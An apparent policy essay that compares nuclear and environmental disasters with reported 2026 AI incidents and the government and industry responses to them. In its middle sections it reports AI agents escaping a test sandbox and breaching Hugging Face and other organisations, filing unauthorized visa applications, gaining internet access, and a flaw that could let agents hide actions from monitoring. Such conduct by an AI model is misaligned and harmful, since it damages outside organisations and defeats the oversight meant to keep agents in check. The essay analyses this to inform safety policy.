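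For years the pandemic had less effect on these rules, despite its far greater effect on the world. Whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory remained disputed, and opinions came to follow party lines. The government issued broader oversight rules in 2024. In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump told officials to suspend funding for dangerous experiments of this kind and to replace the 2024 rules within 120 days. Soares had concluded in 2022 that campaigners had achieved almost nothing here, and the order came three years later. The origin of the virus was still unsettled, but a new government had taken office, which in Kingdon's theory is sometimes the only thing that gives politicians a motive. The next president could easily cancel the order.

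### When a near miss looks like a success

Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio nuclear plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, as the operators at Three Mile Island would later do. At Davis-Besse the reactor was running at low power, somebody found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the core was undamaged. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake could uncover a core at full power, but his warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

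Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley have tested why people learn so little from such events. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked students and NASA staff to judge a fictional manager called Chris, who was in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. Chris was short of time, skipped a review by other engineers and didn't investigate a possible design flaw. Each participant read one of three endings:

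- The mission went well.
- The flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft happened to be lined up with the sun in a way that let it keep working.
- The flaw caused the same problem, the alignment was unlucky, and the spacecraft was lost.

Chris made the same decisions every time, and only luck separated the near miss from the loss. Participants rated Chris about as highly after the near miss as after the trouble-free mission, and much lower after the loss. An organisation that judges managers this way will keep promoting those who take risks until one of them is unlucky.

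Dillon and Tinsley also had participants control a simulated Mars rover and decide whether to drive on or wait when a dust storm was likely. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive. They had been told the odds of damage, so the earlier luck gave them no new information about the danger, but it made the storm feel less threatening.

Surviving a hazard can be real evidence of safety when nobody knows the odds, but usually less than people think. Suppose, with invented figures, that a power station is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. In a dangerous one, a critical valve sticks in 10% of years, and each time there is a 20% chance of an accident. In a safe one, the valve sticks in 1% of years and the chance of an accident is 1%. The valve then sticks and no accident follows. That outcome has a probability of 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08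 in a dangerous station and 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 in a safe one. The probability that the station is dangerous should therefore rise from 50% to

0.08 / (0.08 + 0.0099) ≈ 89%

A manager who saw the same year but recorded only that it passed without an accident would leave the estimate at just under 50%.

Tinsley and Dillon later ran experiments with Matthew Cronin about hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling, and found that the description of a near miss can reverse its effect. People took fewer precautions the next time if they saw the near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, and more if the description drew attention to how easily it could have ended badly. These were mostly decisions about imagined situations, and a government has more information and stronger interests than a person reading a short story, but Davis-Besse suggests that real organisations make the same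 mistake. A company that reports an AI system's failed attempt to escape could write that its safeguards worked, or that the attempt failed only because a password had expired the day before. If both are true, the second description is much more likely to lead to action.

### What five famous cases can show

People discuss these five cases because they are famous, and an accident that leads to a treaty is more likely to become famous. Suppose 10 of 100 serious accidents lead to major reform, and people remember 80% of those 10 and 20% of the other 90. They then remember 8 accidents that led to reform and 18 that didn't, so reform seems to follow 31% of the time when the true figure is 10%.

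The cases also can't show which conditions are necessary. Comparisons like this one usually consider five: an existing institution, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, a ready solution and favourable politics. Five conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and five cases cover at most five of those combinations. People who already know whether a treaty passed will find it particularly hard to judge whether the politics were favourable. A disaster isn't necessary, since countries agreed on the treaties for Antarctica and outer space without one.

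The case for preparing is stronger than the case for any particular list of conditions, because we can check the order of events. The guidelines that preceded the Chernobyl conventions, the framework that preceded the Montreal Protocol and the German phase-out law all existed before the events that made them urgent. The fast results all depended on earlier work, but preparation didn't guarantee success, as the Swiss proposal shows.

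AI would probably leave governments less time to act. The Chernobyl conventions, the fastest treaties in the table, would take up five months of Cotra's twelve-month window. The landmine treaty and the Montreal Protocol would both come too late. AI also has no body like the IAEA, with technical staff whom rival governments trust and experience drafting agreements. If governments want to act within months, they will have to create such a body in advance.

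The cause of an AI accident may also be harder to establish. After Chernobyl, Swedish scientists could tell from their own measurements that the fallout came from a reactor, whereas investigators of an AI accident would depend largely on the developer's logs. This could lead to a dispute like the one over the origin of COVID-19. The Montreal Protocol suggests that countries can sometimes agree on limits before the cause is certain, but by then they had discussed the suspected cause for a decade.

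The largest difference is probably commercial. DuPont could support limits on one product because it expected to sell another. A company asked to stop developing more capable AI has no obvious substitute to sell, although a company with good safeguards might favour strict rules that its rivals would struggle to meet. The nuclear industry had a different incentive to police itself after 1979, because another accident at any plant could turn the public against every plant. AI companies would have the same incentive only if they expected the public to blame the whole industry for one company's accident.

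## What did the AI incidents of 2026 change?

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies admitted that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers. The breaches apparently killed nobody, but their cause was of a kind that safety researchers had long warned about, and ten members of Congress soon called them "warning shots". By early December, companies and governments had had nearly five months to respond, about as long as governments took to agree on the conventions that followed the Chernobyl accident.

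### The breach at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of a large group of AI agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep them away from outside systems. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, whose website developers use to store and share AI models and code. They also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal. Branch (2026) notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that OpenAI had intentionally left some safeguards off for the test.

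OpenAI didn't notice for about a week. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. METR later investigated and counted about 1,200 agents, of which some 700 had joined the attack.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during tests, and Meta and Google reported incidents of their own. Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

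### What the companies stopped and restarted

On 18 August OpenAI said it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended its riskier training for several weeks.

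OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, this time pausing training of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, repaired the flaws the agents found and blocked internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

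The pause led to repairs of specific flaws. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool used in much web software, so the repair also helped companies unconnected to AI. This supports the argument that a pause is most useful when developers have the real system to examine.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the repairs were enough. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

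OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September, saying it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". It released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later, on 17 November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports, a few days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. Whether the delay did any good depends on how much better the new model stays within its instructions.

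The two training pauses add up to about 25 days. A company with the one-month lead that Cotra expects could hardly pause for much longer by itself. Companies that pause together face legal risks. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to "pace" development, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Crowell & Moring.

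### Congress before and after the elections

Congress already had a bill to build on, the FRONTIER Act, which Republican representative Jay Obernolte had introduced in June. It would require developers to report incidents, hire independent auditors and keep assessing the safety of their models. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". On 23 July, three days after OpenAI traced the attack, a "kill switch" bill appeared in the House of Representatives. It would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026).

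Little else happened for several weeks. At the end of July Branch complained that the breach had not yet led to significant oversight by Congress. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation on 10 September. By then OpenAI had published its own account of the breach, and three Anthropic researchers had publicly put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade above 10%. Hawley cited both in his letter to OpenAI, according to *OpenAI faces Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026). He asked OpenAI to answer 16 questions by 1 October and criticised it for removing important details from its report. The breach was two months old when he opened the investigation, so it probably wasn't enough by itself to get the Senate's attention.

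On 15 September, ten representatives from both parties asked House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. They argued that Congress couldn't rely on the companies' risky testing procedures, or on them to choose which incidents to make public. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* quotes their last line: "The Congress may not receive another warning shot." Within two days, the House had begun a recess lasting until after the November elections. It started a day early because Speaker Mike Johnson had cancelled Thursday's votes. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) had already judged the window for action before the elections "essentially shut".

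Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. He wanted AI developers to face the same liability as other manufacturers when a faulty product hurts someone. METR's president, Chris Painter, asked instead for more public information about what AI systems can do, how well safeguards work and what goes wrong. Several senators supported Painter, but the hearing ended without agreement on next steps, according to Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026).

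The elections on 3 November gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. Also in November, members of both parties founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which more than two dozen representatives have joined. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus's members plan to use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out why and to advise Congress on how to respond (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

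By 4 December legislators had drafted three substantial bills: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. MONITOR would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models improve, which might allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

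SAFE has a serious timing problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only 18 months after the bill passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not start until mid-2028, while Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

None of these bills had passed by early December. Any that don't pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The AI measure most likely to pass before then would restrict chip exports. House leaders of both parties supported adding it to the annual defence bill after a scandal over Nvidia's chip sales to China. It could limit China's access to computing power, but it wouldn't require anyone to test AI agents more safely.

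### The White House accord

The White House had begun to supervise new models before the breach. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for developers to give national security agencies early access to models with strong hacking capabilities. The order gave the government no power to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

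By mid-July officials were apparently going further. CNBC cited two people who said the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that it approved releases. Constantin described the same shift on 18 July, two days before OpenAI traced the attack (*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, 2026). In December Hashim and colleagues still described approval before release as the administration's approach in practice. Such approval may be the strongest control the government has, but it didn't result from the breach at Hugging Face. Officials adopted it informally and could drop it the same way.

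Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" on 14 September. Fifteen days later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. In one page, the companies agreed to:

- monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and for attempts to enter other systems
- have an internal team check that the monitoring works
- hire an independent external auditor
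- have an independent committee of the board oversee all of this

The accord is voluntary, but it leaves open turning these steps into law "over time". Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, raised the question of enforcement before the text was public. Trump called the accord "morally binding". At the next day's hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, replied that companies could simply stop being morally bound.

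On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and has 120 days to make recommendations, so they should arrive around the start of February. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the charter also proposes examining whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about breaches and attempts to get past safeguards. Clayton said on 17 October that companies are responsible if their products hack somebody, and cited the visa applications as a reason to consider compulsory reporting.

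His deputy Scott Kupor wants the government to check companies' safety claims itself. But in an interview reported in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he opposed a broad slowdown because other countries would carry on. Tan's model of the race makes the same assumption.

The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, the companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls and will "aim" to have a board committee meet. These deadlines give outsiders something to check, but the accord has no penalty for missing them.

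### Regulators, states and China

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. An official confirmed the investigation to Reuters on 30 September, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach.

States had also started earlier, with SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York. Crowell & Moring thinks the recent breaches helped prompt further state laws on transparency and incident reporting, and mentions safety audits in Illinois and a new California process for validating AI auditors. California legislators introduce most bills early in the year, so the auditor rules were probably under way before July.

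On 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced that it and China would have a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. Such contact could make mutual restraint easier, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

### Old plans and new ones

The table sets out which responses came after the breach and which have legal force.

| Response | Under way before July? | Does it bind anyone? | Last reported state |
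|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses | No | No | OpenAI resumed on 1 October; Anthropic's lasted several weeks |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | No | No | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | It would | Revised, not passed |
| "Kill switch", MONITOR and SAFE bills | No | They would | Not passed |
| White House review of new models | Yes | Not formally | Apparently still in use |
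| White House accord | No | No | First deadline on 31 December |
| Super Intelligence Force | No | No, it advises | Report due around February |
| Federal Trade Commission investigation | Yes | The commission can enforce existing law | Confirmed in September |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | SB 53 in force, RAISE from January 2027 |
| US–China incident channel | Unclear | It sets no limits on AI | Announced in September |

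Everything in the table that already has legal force was under way before July. The responses that clearly began afterwards are voluntary or still need to be voted on. Some of the newer state laws may be exceptions, but they don't give any federal official the power to stop a dangerous model.

Still, the incidents seem to have affected older plans. The original FRONTIER Act had support from both parties. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised it to expand incident reporting, add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not signed on to her changes by early December, so the stronger bill may have fewer supporters.

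### Comparing the incidents with earlier disasters

OpenAI said that its own agents had carried out the attack, so there was no dispute over its origin like the one over COVID-19. But people still disagree about what went wrong. Branch blames choices that OpenAI made about the test, while Hawley sees a faulty product whose maker should pay. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, argues that the companies are losing control of the technology. These views lead to different remedies, from testing rules and liability to Sanders's bill, which would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator has set safety rules. Outsiders also have only part of the evidence, because OpenAI removed details from its report and METR and Redwood's investigation was limited in scope.

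**Harm across borders** was much less evident. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but the known damage was mostly to computer systems, and no other government had to protect its population from the agents. In this respect the breach resembles Three Mile Island more than Chernobyl. The United States can correct most of the failures by regulating its own companies, and other countries have had little reason to demand a treaty.

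Some **solutions** were ready. The representatives who wrote in September could point to dozens of bipartisan bills, but legislators had not agreed on the main questions. In December they were still divided over whether federal rules should replace state ones, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. The measures in the accord were easier to adopt because many developers already had internal safety teams and several states had similar rules, which fits Kingdon's theory. The MONITOR and SAFE bills came more than two months after the letter about warning shots.

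The institutions for responding to AI incidents were weak. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear regulator could change its own rules. In AI, the Commerce Department has a centre that evaluates models, but the voluntary scheme from June gives the government no authority to block one. METR and Redwood had the expertise to investigate but depended on OpenAI for access. The Super Intelligence Force has to spend its first four months writing recommendations, so if a second breach happened during that time, the government would still be deciding on its procedures.

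**Political will** is the hardest condition to judge. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, but a single poll taken after the breach can't show how many people changed their minds because of the breach. In an exit poll in November, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. But the question combined AI with data centres, and voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Many voters may have been more worried about electricity and water than about escaped agents.

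The Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, which means 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer in early December.

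### Did the warnings work?

Someone who thinks the incidents made a difference can point to how much changed after July. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, found flaws it hadn't known about and repaired them. Two weeks after calling fears about AI a hoax, the president was asking companies to hire auditors. General calls to do something about AI became detailed bills, which Hashim and colleagues consider an immensely positive sign. Nat Purser, who works on policy for an organisation that supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that she was more optimistic about federal regulation than a year earlier. She credited state laws and public interest.

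It is also too early, by historical standards, to count the lack of a federal law as a failure, because the Oil Pollution Act and the Convention on Nuclear Safety both took longer than five months.

There is also a strong case that companies and politicians changed little in response to the warnings. OpenAI resumed training after 11 days and released a more capable model within two months. The House went home just after ten of its members asked it to act. The accord mostly promises things that many developers already did, and officials have ruled out the broad slowdown that some campaigners want. Congress has let similar chances pass before. In 2024 a bipartisan group in the Senate recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI and its safeguards, but Congress did little about it, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*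 (2026).

Part of the disagreement is about how much time is left. If transformative AI is ten years away, five months of argument followed by a law in 2027 or 2028 would be a quick response. If Lifland and colleagues are right, the same law could take effect after AI had taken over the research the law was meant to limit. Temporary fixes would then matter more than usual, because they might be the only ones in place.

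If another group of agents escaped, OpenAI would probably notice sooner than it did in July, because it has been reviewing its models' activity ever since. Some state laws would require a report, but the deadline would start only when the company discovered the breach. Unless one of the bills had passed, the Commerce Secretary would have no power to halt the work, and the company would decide when to stop training and when to start again.
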